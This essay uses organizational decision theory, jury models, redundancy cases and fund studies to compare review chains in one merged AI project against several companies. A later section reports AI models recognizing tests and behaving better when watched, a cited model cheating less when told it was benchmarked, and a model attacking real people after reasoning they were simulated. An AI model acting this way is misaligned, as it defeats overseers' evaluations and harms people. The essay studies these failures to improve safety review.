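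The reversal, where the hierarchy approves bad projects and the polyarchy doesn't, therefore happens only when the share of good projects is in a middle range, which is 23% to 61% for a gap of 0.7. In the worked example 80% of models are safe, so with equal stakes the hierarchy still approves fewer unsafe models. But making unsafe models more harmful has the same effect on the chosen cut-offs as making them more common. With 80% of models safe, the reversal happens at harm-to-benefit ratios between 2.6 and 13.3.

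| Harm-to-benefit ratio | Hierarchy of 2: safe approved | Hierarchy of 2: unsafe approved | Polyarchy of 2: safe approved | Polyarchy of 2: unsafe approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.8 | 80 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.8 | 72.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.8 | 72.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 56 | 0 | 72.8 | 0 |

At a ratio of 3 the hierarchy is still better overall, because it approves 7.2 more safe models. Above 4 the polyarchy is better.

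This is the best theoretical argument that several projects could be safer than one, but it depends heavily on the assumption that some cut-off stops every unsafe model. A model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards would pass any cut-off. If errors instead follow a bell curve, and so have no maximum size, the reversal disappears at the ratios where it would be most useful. At a ratio of 4, two firms that choose their own cut-offs approve 3.8 unsafe models and a two-layer hierarchy approves 1.8. At a ratio of 40, the figures are 0.47 and 0.25. The polyarchy approves about twice as many in both cases, compared with nine times as many at fixed pass rates.

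The difference almost vanishes if both arrangements must approve the same number of projects. Sah and Stiglitz also considered this case, and again found that the polyarchy uses stricter cut-offs. Suppose there is only enough computing power for 70 of the 100 candidate models. If the errors follow a bell curve, the hierarchy's 70 would include 1.3 unsafe models and the polyarchy's 1.4.

### The externality between firms

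When two firms each maximize their own profits, both set cut-offs that are too lenient to maximize their combined profits. A firm that approves a good project counts the whole gain, although the other firm would often have approved the project anyway. When it approves a bad one, the other firm would probably have refused it, so most of that loss would otherwise have been avoided. *Context and Aggregation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the published version of Sah and Stiglitz's paper, bureaus in a hierarchy should be the most lenient, independent firms stricter, and firms that share their profits the strictest.

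The table uses errors that follow a bell curve and a true harm-to-benefit ratio of 4. In the last two rows, whoever runs the organization bears only a quarter of the harm from unsafe models and so acts as if the ratio were 1.

| Two reviewers | Safe models approved (of 80) | Unsafe models approved (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, fixed pass rates | 64.8 | 0.8 |
| Polyarchy, fixed pass rates | 79.2 | 7.2 |
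| Hierarchy, chosen cut-offs | 71.5 | 1.8 |
| Independent firms, chosen cut-offs | 76.8 | 3.8 |
| Firms that share profits, chosen cut-offs | 72.8 | 2.1 |
| Hierarchy bearing a quarter of the harm | 76.9 | 4.5 |
| Independent firms bearing a quarter of the harm | 79.6 | 9.1 |

Sharing profits removes nearly half of the firms' commission errors. A merged project would have this advantage over separate companies if its divisions could each approve models but all answered to the same owner.

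Who pays for the harm matters even more. An AI company that releases an unsafe model may lose customers and face lawsuits, but it can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the people harmed might have no dealings with it. If companies bear a quarter of the harm, they approve more unsafe models than they would at fixed pass rates. The argument that independent companies will be stricter because nobody checks their decisions therefore holds only if they are made to pay for the harm, such as through strict liability or compulsory insurance. Racing between the companies would weaken the argument further. A merged project has the same problem if its leaders bear little of the harm, although it starts out approving fewer unsafe models.

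The externality also affects how carefully firms review projects. A firm that improves its tests takes more of the good projects and leaves a worse selection for its rival, so firms may spend more on testing than would maximize their joint profit. The extra testing might be welcome in AI, where most of the benefit of better tests goes to the public. Sah and Stiglitz couldn't say in general which arrangement leads to more careful review.

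### Longer chains

*Fallibility and Sequential Decision-Making* (Koh, 1994) extends the analysis to any number of reviewers who all want what is best for the organization. Each reviewer should use a lower cut-off as a hierarchy grows and a higher one as a polyarchy grows. With bell-curve errors and a ratio of 4, each reviewer in a five-layer hierarchy would pass 54% of unsafe models, compared with 30% in a two-layer one. The five layers together would still approve fewer unsafe models (0.9 instead of 1.8) and more safe ones (74.7 instead of 71.5). In a five-member polyarchy, each reviewer would pass only about 1% of unsafe models, and together they would approve 1.3. At fixed pass rates, the five-layer hierarchy would approve 0.01 unsafe models and the five-member polyarchy 13.4.

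If the reviewers always work in the same order, later reviewers should be more lenient in a hierarchy, because they see a better selection of projects, and stricter in a polyarchy. Koh also shows that which arrangement is better can depend on the exact pattern of errors. In one of his examples, the polyarchy is better at every level of project quality where review is worthwhile. In another, the better arrangement changes three times as quality improves.

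### Voting as if your vote decides

Juries raise the same problem in a sharper form. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that if jurors think strategically, requiring a unanimous vote to convict can increase both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Many people expect the rule to increase only wrongful acquittals and to protect innocent defendants. Under the rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict. In that case the others have presumably seen evidence of guilt, so a juror who believes the defendant is innocent may discount that impression and vote to convict.

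The worked example shows how this could happen with AI models. Suppose each reviewer's tests give either a clean or a suspicious result, and 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones look clean. A reviewer working alone with equal stakes approves only the clean ones. If two reviewers must both approve and one gets a suspicious result, that reviewer's vote matters only if the other approves. Among the models that look suspicious to one reviewer and clean to the other, 69% are safe, so it seems better to approve.

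If both reviewers always reasoned this way, the other's approval would mean nothing. In equilibrium, each approves a third of the suspicious models, and together they approve 69.7 safe models and 4.4 unsafe ones. A single reviewer would approve 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so adding the second reviewer makes both errors more common.

However, reviewers have no reason to relax if approving an unsafe model is more than 2.25 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. A second layer is worth having above the same ratio, because the models on which one reviewer would be tempted to go along with the other are the ones the second layer is meant to stop. For three layers, both thresholds are 10.1. In this example, reviewers who share the organization's aims relax only when it has more layers than the stakes justify.

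At a ratio of 1,000, reviewers have no reason to relax with six layers, but with twelve, each would approve a third of the suspicious models. Compared with six layers, twelve would approve fewer safe models (35 instead of 42.5) and about 70% more unsafe ones. Feddersen and Pesendorfer likewise found that a larger jury can convict more innocent people. In their model, the chance of a mistake falls to zero as the jury grows under every rule except unanimity, where it never falls below a certain level. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this result for unanimity the jury paradox.

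*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the argument in the laboratory. Groups of three or six people, each with a private clue, voted by majority or unanimity rule on which of two states was true. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But wrongful convictions did not increase with group size, contrary to the theory. So people do seem to vote strategically, but this may not make unanimity as dangerous as the model implies.

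Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, objected that the model leaves out two features of real trials. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial, which may lead to a retrial. In the 1997 draft, Coughlan identified conditions under which either feature makes it rational for jurors to vote on their own impressions, and unanimity then does better than any other rule. For an AI project, this suggests letting reviewers compare evidence before they vote and sending a disputed AI model back for more tests instead of rejecting it permanently. It's unclear how much discussion would help by itself. In an interview in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen said that unanimity seemed to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

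### An experiment with hierarchies and polyarchies

Christensen and colleagues tested Sah and Stiglitz's predictions more directly. They recruited 176 people to judge pictures of a red circle. Each picture was good or bad depending on the circle's size and position, a rule participants had to learn from experience. After 100 practice pictures, each person judged up to 200 more, either alone or with an anonymous partner in a hierarchy or polyarchy. Approving a good picture earned a point, approving a bad one lost a point, and rejecting a picture had no effect on the score. The table gives the results for the last 50 pictures.

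| Arrangement | Bad pictures rejected | Good pictures rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 88.6% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Hierarchy of 2 | 92.7% | 29.4% | 82.4% |
| Polyarchy of 2 | 75.6% | 4.0% | 85.7% |

People in the hierarchy lowered their cut-offs, as they should in theory, but not by enough to offset the strictness of needing two approvals. They were also worse than people working alone at telling good pictures from bad ones. People in the polyarchy did not raise their cut-offs, even when they shared their earnings. When one partner always went first, that person became more lenient, though in theory they should have become stricter.

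In line with the simple prediction, the polyarchy approved more of the bad pictures (24%) than the hierarchy (7%). This weakens the case for several projects, which depends on independent reviewers becoming stricter. It supports the case for a merger only mildly, because reviewers in the hierarchy did relax.

*Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, an earlier working paper by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien on the same experiment, lets us estimate how much relaxing reduced the benefit of a second review. Over all 200 pictures, a person working alone would approve about 18% of the bad ones. Two people in a hierarchy who kept the same standards would approve 5.9%, but the real pairs approved 7.7%. They therefore lost about a seventh of the benefit of a second layer by relaxing.

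The working paper also compares individuals and finds a larger change. Members of the hierarchy rejected 70% of the bad pictures they saw, against an expected 82%. But some of this drop would occur even if nobody relaxed, because the second person sees only the bad pictures that the first accepted, and these tend to be harder. The predicted results for pairs imply that two people with unchanged standards would average about 75%.

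The two versions differ on whether unclear roles help. In the working paper, people seemed to relax mainly when they always held the same position, and Christensen and colleagues suggested that switching positions at random could stop them leaving the work to their partners. The published version, which uses a different statistical analysis, found lower cut-offs and less sharp judgment in the hierarchy whether or not positions changed. It attributes the loss of sharpness mostly to poor feedback. A person in a hierarchy learns whether a picture was good only if both partners approve it, and the first person never sees what would have happened to the pictures they turned down.

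Students judging circles for an hour are also very different from engineers judging an AI model. The students had equal stakes, no careers to protect and no chance to talk. Some managers may become stricter in a hierarchy. The working paper cites a study by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, which found that middle managers passed on fewer ideas when there were more levels above them.

### Reviewers in a merged AGI project

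In a merged project, the technical teams would know that a safety team and a board would check their decisions. The board would know that everything it saw had already passed several reviews, so by Koh's reasoning it should have the lowest cut-off. This would be sensible if earlier reviewers had filtered out most of the unsafe models, but dangerous if they had been lenient because they were counting on the board.

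Reviewers who cared about the full harm from an unsafe model would have little reason to relax unless the project had too many layers. Reviewers who care more about deadlines are the greater risk. Suppose the true harm-to-benefit ratio is 5, but the staff of a two-layer project treat both errors as equally bad because a delayed model costs them a bonus. In the example with clean and suspicious results, the project would then approve 4.4 unsafe models instead of 0.8. Adding layers would be a poor remedy, since each new one would give these reviewers another reason to approve doubtful models.

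Written thresholds would help by limiting each reviewer's discretion. If a certain test result required every layer to refuse the model, no reviewer could excuse that result on the grounds that a colleague had approved the model. Reviewers could also record their verdicts and reasons before learning what the others thought, which would make it harder to copy or rely on one another.

A project could occasionally slip a deliberately flawed model into review to test whether reviewers catch the worst dangers. Telling each reviewer afterwards whether they had caught the flaw could also provide the feedback that people in the experiment lacked. The project's leaders could then track how often each reviewer passed unsafe models and see whether that rate rose when they added another layer of review.

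## Do the layers make the same mistakes?

A hierarchy can also fail when all its reviewers stay careful, because a second review adds little if both layers miss the same hazards. The figures so far mostly rest on the assumption that reviewers' errors are independent.

Suppose all the reviewers in a chain share one judgment with probability c and otherwise judge independently. A hierarchy of n layers then passes a model with probability c × p + (1 − c)pⁿ. Here c is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, so studies that measure such correlations can help us choose a realistic value.

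If c is 0.5, each reviewer still passes 20% of unsafe models, but two layers together pass 12% instead of 4%. A third layer lowers this only to 10.4%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 10%, because repeating a shared judgment doesn't change it. The table gives the number of safe models approved (out of 80), followed by the number of unsafe models approved (out of 20).

| Arrangement | Independent errors | Half of judgments shared | All judgments shared |
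|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of 2 | 64.8 / 0.8 | 68.4 / 2.4 | 72 / 4 |
| Hierarchy of 3 | 58.3 / 0.16 | 65.2 / 2.1 | 72 / 4 |
| Hierarchy of 5 | 47.2 / 0.01 | 59.6 / 2.0 | 72 / 4 |
| Polyarchy of 2 | 79.2 / 7.2 | 75.6 / 5.6 | 72 / 4 |
| Polyarchy of 5 | 80.0 / 13.4 | 76.0 / 8.7 | 72 / 4 |

The more correlated the reviewers' judgments are, the closer every arrangement comes to the results of a single reviewer. The hierarchy approves more unsafe models than it would if its reviewers judged independently, and the polyarchy approves fewer. If the reviewers always agree, the two arrangements approve the same models.

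Shared errors matter most when approving an unsafe model is much worse than rejecting a safe one. When errors were independent, six layers were worth having even if it was 1,000 times as bad. If half of all judgments are shared, at least two unsafe models per batch get through, however many layers there are. The approvals then do more harm than good once approving an unsafe model is more than about 31 times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

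The 10% floor comes partly from assuming that judgments are either wholly shared or wholly independent. Unsafe models probably vary more gradually in how hard they are to recognize. If their pass rates follow a beta distribution (a standard distribution for probabilities) with the same average and correlation, two layers still pass 12% of unsafe models, but five pass 5.9% and ten pass 3.4%. This version has no floor, but it takes eight layers to catch roughly as many unsafe models as two independent ones would.

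### Sharing within companies and between them

Correlated errors also change the earlier comparison, in which five companies with two layers each had an 18.5% chance of approving at least one unsafe model and a merged project had a 4% chance. The effect depends on which layers make the same mistakes.

| Shared judgments | One project, two layers | Five companies, two layers each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 18.5% |
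| Half, but only within each company | 12% | 47.2% |
| Half, but only between companies | 4% | 11.2% |
| All, but only between companies | 4% | 4% |
| Half, among all reviewers everywhere | 12% | 19.2% |
| All, among all reviewers everywhere | 20% | 20% |

If the companies always reach the same verdict, five of them are no more likely than one to let an unsafe model through. This could happen if every company's lower layer used one standard test and every upper layer used another. Separate companies do worst when the two layers within each company tend to make the same mistakes but different companies make different ones. The second layer then catches few of the first layer's mistakes, and there are still five chances to approve an unsafe model.

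When all reviewers share half their judgments, the merged project's risk triples while the five companies' risk barely changes, so the advantage of merging is smaller.

If the five companies always agree, the chance that any of them approves an unsafe model is lower, but the average number of unsafe approvals stays the same. Each company still approves 4% of its unsafe candidates, but either all five approve or none do. That is an improvement if the first unsafe model would do nearly all the damage, as in a global catastrophe, but not if people would need the other companies' safe systems to limit the harm.

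### Why reviewers share mistakes

In the committees that Sah describes, an extra member helps because each member has a different part of the limited information about a project. The board of an AI project may instead read a report that the safety team based on the technical team's test results. If the technical team never tested for some ability, nobody further up has any evidence about it, so even a clever and careful board can make the same mistake.

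Reviewers with similar backgrounds can make the same mistakes even when they see different evidence. Sah points out that people have biases that they and others may not notice. Reviewers who studied the same subjects, worked together for years and own shares in the same company may all find the same danger implausible, and then none of them will notice the others' error.

Extra layers reduce the errors caused by occasional deference to an earlier approval, but they don't help against a hazard that nobody knows how to test for. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's approval without question half the time, the two layers pass 12% of unsafe models, the same as when half their judgments are shared. But if each later reviewer separately decides whether to defer, three layers pass 7.2% and five pass 2.6%.

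Errors can also start in the reporting. A technical team might write that it saw no sign of deception in forty tests, and the board might hear that the model isn't deceptive. Everyone who relies on the second version then shares the same error. Sah notes that people who exchange information may also contaminate each other's judgment.

### When redundancy backfires

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One of his reasons was that backups can fail together, and adding a backup can create a new way for this to happen.

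Sagan's example, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the number of engines on an airliner. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If one working engine is enough to fly, a two-engine plane then has about 80% of the risk of a one-engine plane, but a three-engine plane has about 120%. Boeing made a similar calculation when it gave the 777 two engines.

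One persuasive reviewer can lead a whole committee to approve an unsafe model, just as one burning engine can bring down a plane. Suppose a committee must be unanimous but talks before it votes, and a member who wrongly favors an unsafe model has a 40% chance of convincing everyone else. Two members would then pass 16.8% of unsafe models and three would pass 22.3%, compared with 20% for one reviewer alone. This calculation overstates the danger because it leaves out members who persuade the others to refuse, but the risk is another reason for reviewers to record their verdicts before they talk.

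A backup can also encourage people to take risks that the backup doesn't cover. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold might stop a rubber seal called an O-ring from working. Four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold impaired both. Some people instead blame the launch on schedule pressure, or on rules that had made known problems seem normal.

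Sagan also worried about shirking, the relaxed standards that the previous section examined. Shirking can be hard to distinguish from shared error. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had reviewed it, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that each reviewer relied on the others. But if 100 people each had even a 5% independent chance of noticing the switches, the chance that at least one would notice was 99.4%. So either almost nobody looked, or something, such as an incorrect drawing, hid the fault from everyone who did.

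Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought. No public data showed how strong these effects were, and larger forces have advantages too. For example, one traitor is a disaster in a force of five guards but may not be in a force of twenty. A larger force can also adopt the rule used for nuclear weapons, that nobody handles anything critical alone.

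That two-person rule is a small hierarchy, and it suits AI well if the worry is bribery or sabotage. If an outsider gets one reviewer to approve everything, unsafe approvals in the worked example rise from 0.8 to 4 in the two-layer hierarchy, while the two-member polyarchy approves all 20 unsafe models. However, Bunn also warned that hiring guards in a hurry can mean weaker background checks and less training. A merged project that grew quickly would be tempted to vet and train its reviewers less too.

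In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, Jones (2025) estimates that common causes, which make backups fail together, typically account for a tenth of all failures, and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. If a tenth of the reviewers' judgments were shared in the worked example, two layers would pass 5.6% of unsafe models and three would pass 2.7%, and the rate would not fall below 2% however many layers were added. Those rates would be quite good, but AI reviewers' judgments seem to be much more alike than that.

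### AI systems as reviewers

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that it is now typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. AI reviewers are cheap to run, so a developer could add dozens of layers. Whether those layers would help depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

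Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A group of k judges with average correlation ρ is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the nine models were worth about 2.2, and no number of such judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators, across three sets of questions, were between 4.0 and 5.8.

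With a correlation of 0.39, two layers in the worked example would pass about 10% of unsafe models. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, which would almost never happen if they were independent. At this correlation, the all-or-nothing version of shared judgment predicts about 127 such questions, and the gradual version predicts about 47. The gradual version therefore seems more realistic for AI reviewers. Under it, the share of unsafe models that pass would keep falling a little with each extra layer instead of levelling off at a fixed minimum.

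Other kinds of question give similar results:

- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.
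- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so that thirty estimates from different models would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve. In the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family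 weren't distinguishably more alike than others.

Kim and colleagues also found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. A company that uses its own model to review its next one could have this problem, since both models may have learned the same misconception from the same training data.

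Their simulation of a job market shows how correlation increases the share of applicants that every employer in a polyarchy rejects. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranked highest. If twenty employers had ranked people independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Similarly, if several AI companies used similar AI reviewers, they might all turn down the same safe but unusual model, and the main advantage of having several companies would be much smaller.

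Some pairs of models are more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how different 38 models were by compressing their answers together. Two texts that share a lot of structure compress better as a pair. After adjusting for chance agreement, the score for shared mistakes was about half as high for the most different pairs as for the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167). Comparing only the meanings of the answers didn't reveal this pattern.

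If a developer could halve the share of common judgments in the same way, from 0.5 to 0.25, two layers would pass 8% of unsafe models, a lower share than any number of layers could reach at 0.5. They would also approve 66.6 safe models, slightly more than three layers would at 0.5. Replacing one of two similar reviewers with one who judges differently can therefore help more than adding a third.

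These tasks are not much like deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release, because they have answer keys and most take a model seconds. The correlations could be lower when reviewers run their own investigations and gather different evidence, or higher when no training data describes the danger.

### Models that recognize tests

A candidate model can also cause every layer to make the same mistake. If it recognizes tests and behaves well in them, reviewers who run different tests will all see good behavior. Suppose that one unsafe model in ten does this reliably, and that each layer still passes 20% of unsafe models overall. Two layers would then pass 11% of unsafe models, and adding more layers would never reduce that below 10%.

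Recent models often treat a situation as a test. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had done so internally and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures in a critical post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and finds it unclear how common the problem really is. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how far the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

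A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the related Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that statement and 53% with it. Reviewers who saw only runs with the statement would conclude that Fable 5.2 cheats about 7% of the time, roughly a fifth of its rate without the statement. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

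Reviewers may also excuse bad behavior because a model thought it was in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a project's safety team might accept the excuse and pass it on to the board with the results.

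A deceptive model would probably fool several companies as easily as one project. Neither merging the companies nor adding more reviewers who watch the same kind of test would do much about this danger. A layer helps more if it relies on evidence that the model can't easily control, such as its internal activity or records of what it did in ordinary use. Even those records have limits, because UK AISI's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

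### Would one project or several have more varied reviewers?

Several companies would probably have more varied reviewers overall than a merged project, because they hire different people and develop different tests. A merged project would tend to settle on one set of tests and one AI reviewer, and its staff would learn what their leaders wanted to hear. Jones recommends using parts from different manufacturers for much the same reason.

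However, variety between companies doesn't by itself stop unsafe models. If one company's unusual test reveals a hazard, that company can reject its own model, but the other four can still approve theirs. In a polyarchy, variety mostly helps safe models get approved, since a company with different views may accept what others wrongly rejected. Variety prevents commission errors only if companies share their tests or a regulator requires every company to use them.

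A merged project could use the same variety to block more unsafe models by putting it in a single chain. It could take its first layer of reviewers from one former company and its second from another, and have each layer use its own tests and a different AI model. Competing companies are unlikely to let each other's staff examine an unreleased model so closely. If half of all judgments are shared within a company and none between companies, this chain would pass 4% of unsafe models, while two layers from the same company would pass 12%.

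Differences between reviewers are hard to maintain. After a few years in one organization, the reviewers might share 80% of their judgments, and two layers would then pass 16.8% of unsafe models, only slightly better than the 19.2% risk for five companies whose reviewers all share half of their judgments. The studies of language models suggest that AI reviewers are already alike across companies, so a merger might not reduce their variety much. There is less evidence about how alike human reviewers are.

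An outside institute with its own staff and tests could also give separate companies a more independent layer of review. But if one institute reviewed every company's models, a gap in its tests would affect all the companies.

Either kind of organization could measure how often its layers make the same mistakes. Two layers could separately examine the same set of deliberately flawed models, like those suggested earlier for catching relaxed reviewers. Suppose each layer misses a fifth of 50 such models. About 2 would get past both layers if their errors were independent, and about 6 if the layers shared half their judgments. The test would probably understate how often the layers make the same mistakes, because people can plant only the kinds of flaws they have already thought of.

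## What studies of real organizations show

To test the theory on real organizations, a researcher has to know how many people had to approve each project, which projects the organization rejected, and how those projects would have done. Most organizations don't keep this information. Mutual funds come closest to providing it. American funds must report their holdings regularly, and the stocks they reject keep trading, so anyone can check later whether a fund was right to reject them.

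### Stock-picking funds

*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) used these reports for the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's predictions. The data cover 609 US stock funds and 153,457 purchases over ten quarters, from late 2004 to early 2007. Csaszar sorted the funds using descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. One fund, where a team of seven vetted every investment, is a hierarchy in the sense used here, while another, where five outside advisers each picked eight to 15 stocks, is a polyarchy. One person ran 324 of the funds, 233 decided by consensus, and 52 divided their money among managers who bought independently.

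Csaszar counted a stock as a candidate for a fund if the fund had held it at some point in the last seven quarters. Buying a candidate was a commission error if its return over the next quarter was below the average for the fund's candidates. Failing to buy one that matched or beat the average was an omission error. Since funds buy different numbers of stocks from different lists, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 simulated ones that picked the same number of stocks at random from the same list. A fund's score is the number of standard deviations by which its errors exceeded the simulated average.

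| Who decides | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Omission score | Commission score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers by consensus | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| One manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Managers independently | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

All three predictions held. Compared with consensus funds, funds with independent managers bought more stocks and made smaller omission errors but larger commission errors. After allowing for size, market risk and investment style, their omission score was 0.16 lower and their commission score 0.15 higher. Csaszar writes that they bought 30–50% more stocks, but the coefficients in the article's regressions imply 72–91% more. Funds with one manager didn't differ significantly from consensus funds on any of the three measures.

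The two scores add up to roughly zero for every kind of fund, so no kind picked stocks better than chance overall. Structure explained very little of the variation between funds. Even with all the other characteristics included, the regressions accounted for about 2% of the variation in omission errors and 1% in commission errors. Csaszar expected small effects because stock returns are close to random. He argues that structure should matter more where good projects are easier to recognize.

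### Why consensus funds bought so much

The gap in purchases is much smaller than the formulas predict when they assume a fixed pass rate for each manager. The average fund chose from about 195 stocks a quarter, and a manager working alone bought about 7.8% of that number. Two managers who each approved 7.8% independently would agree on about one stock a quarter (195 × 0.078²). If either could buy alone, they would buy about 29. The funds with independent managers bought 26, close to the prediction, but the consensus funds bought 16 instead of one.

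A fund has to invest its clients' money in something, so managers who need each other's consent presumably talk until they agree on enough stocks, or go along with each other's suggestions. Reviewers at an AI company that had to release something every few months might do the same. If so, a second layer of approval would stop fewer unsafe models than in the worked example.

Csaszar also mentions Procter & Gamble, where new product proposals often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If the reviews had been independent and each had approved 90% of good proposals, only 1.5% of good proposals would have reached the chief executive. The reviews therefore can't have worked like the layers in the formulas. Either the later reviewers rarely refused anything, or they mostly agreed with the earlier ones, or the reviews improved the proposals. Sah and Stiglitz's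 model leaves out the last possibility, because its reviewers can only say yes or no.

### How far the fund results can be trusted

The error scores are harder to interpret than the number of purchases. When two funds buy the same number of stocks from the same list, the one that buys more losers must also miss more winners, so simple counts of the two errors would rise or fall together. The scores can move in opposite directions only because they account for the size of each gain or loss.

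Csaszar illustrates the scores with six stocks that return −5%, −2%, −1%, 1%, 3% and 4%. Three stocks picked at random would have, on average, total losses of 4% and total missed gains of 4%. A fund that bought the three with the largest swings (−5%, 3% and 4%) would have losses of 5% and missed gains of 1%. Independent managers show this pattern of larger losses and smaller missed gains, so they seem to have bought more volatile stocks.

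This could still be an effect of structure. Managers probably disagree most about volatile stocks, and a fund with independent managers buys a stock even if only one of them likes it. But such funds might also attract bolder managers. Csaszar has some evidence against this. Bolder managers would probably have sold differently too, but structure made no significant difference to errors in selling. Fund managers explained that they thought carefully about purchases but often sold semi-automatically, for instance when a price fell to a preset level.

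Csaszar knew each fund's structure only as of December 2007, after the purchases. This probably matters little, since only four of 500 funds changed structure during that year. A bigger weakness is that when a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they decided by consensus. Some of the 233 consensus funds may have had independent managers, which would make the measured gap too small.

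Fund managers also face much lower stakes than AI developers. They make thousands of small decisions, a bad purchase costs about as much as a missed good one, and they can sell a stock they regret. The study is good evidence that more projects go ahead when one person's approval is enough, but it gives little idea of how many more AI models would be approved under that rule. It also compares rules within single organizations, rather than comparing one organization to several competitors. This is consistent with the view that a merged project would be about as lenient as separate companies if each of its divisions could approve a model.

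### Investing on one partner's vote

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, use different decision rules depending on the company's stage. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest such firms in the US, and 35 replied. For the youngest companies, 60% of the firms let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% let a single partner go ahead unless someone vetoed the investment. The share that let one partner decide fell to 20% for companies at the next stage and was lower still for mature startups. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were switching between rules.

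*Catching outliers*, a later version of the paper by Malenko and colleagues, reports that the firms' stated reason was to catch outliers. More than half of venture-backed startups fail completely, while a few make enormous returns. In the paper's model, each partner can judge a different feature of a startup, such as its team, product or market, and the startup's value is the sum of these features. If extreme values for a feature are fairly common, a hugely successful startup usually owes its success to one exceptional feature and is ordinary in other ways, so most partners see nothing special and a majority vote rejects it. If extreme values are rare, the best startups tend to be good in many ways, and a majority recognizes them.

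Malenko and colleagues compared voting rules for a fund with five partners and 25 investments. They calculated that the chance of making at least one investment that returned ten times its cost was 55.7% if one partner's support was enough, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity.

An investor can't lose more than they put into a startup, so it makes sense to concentrate on finding the rare success. With AI models, the rare, extreme outcomes that people worry about most are harmful, so the same reasoning supports the opposite rule. If a disastrous model usually has one terrible feature and is otherwise ordinary, only one reviewer may see the danger, and that reviewer's objection should be enough to stop it.

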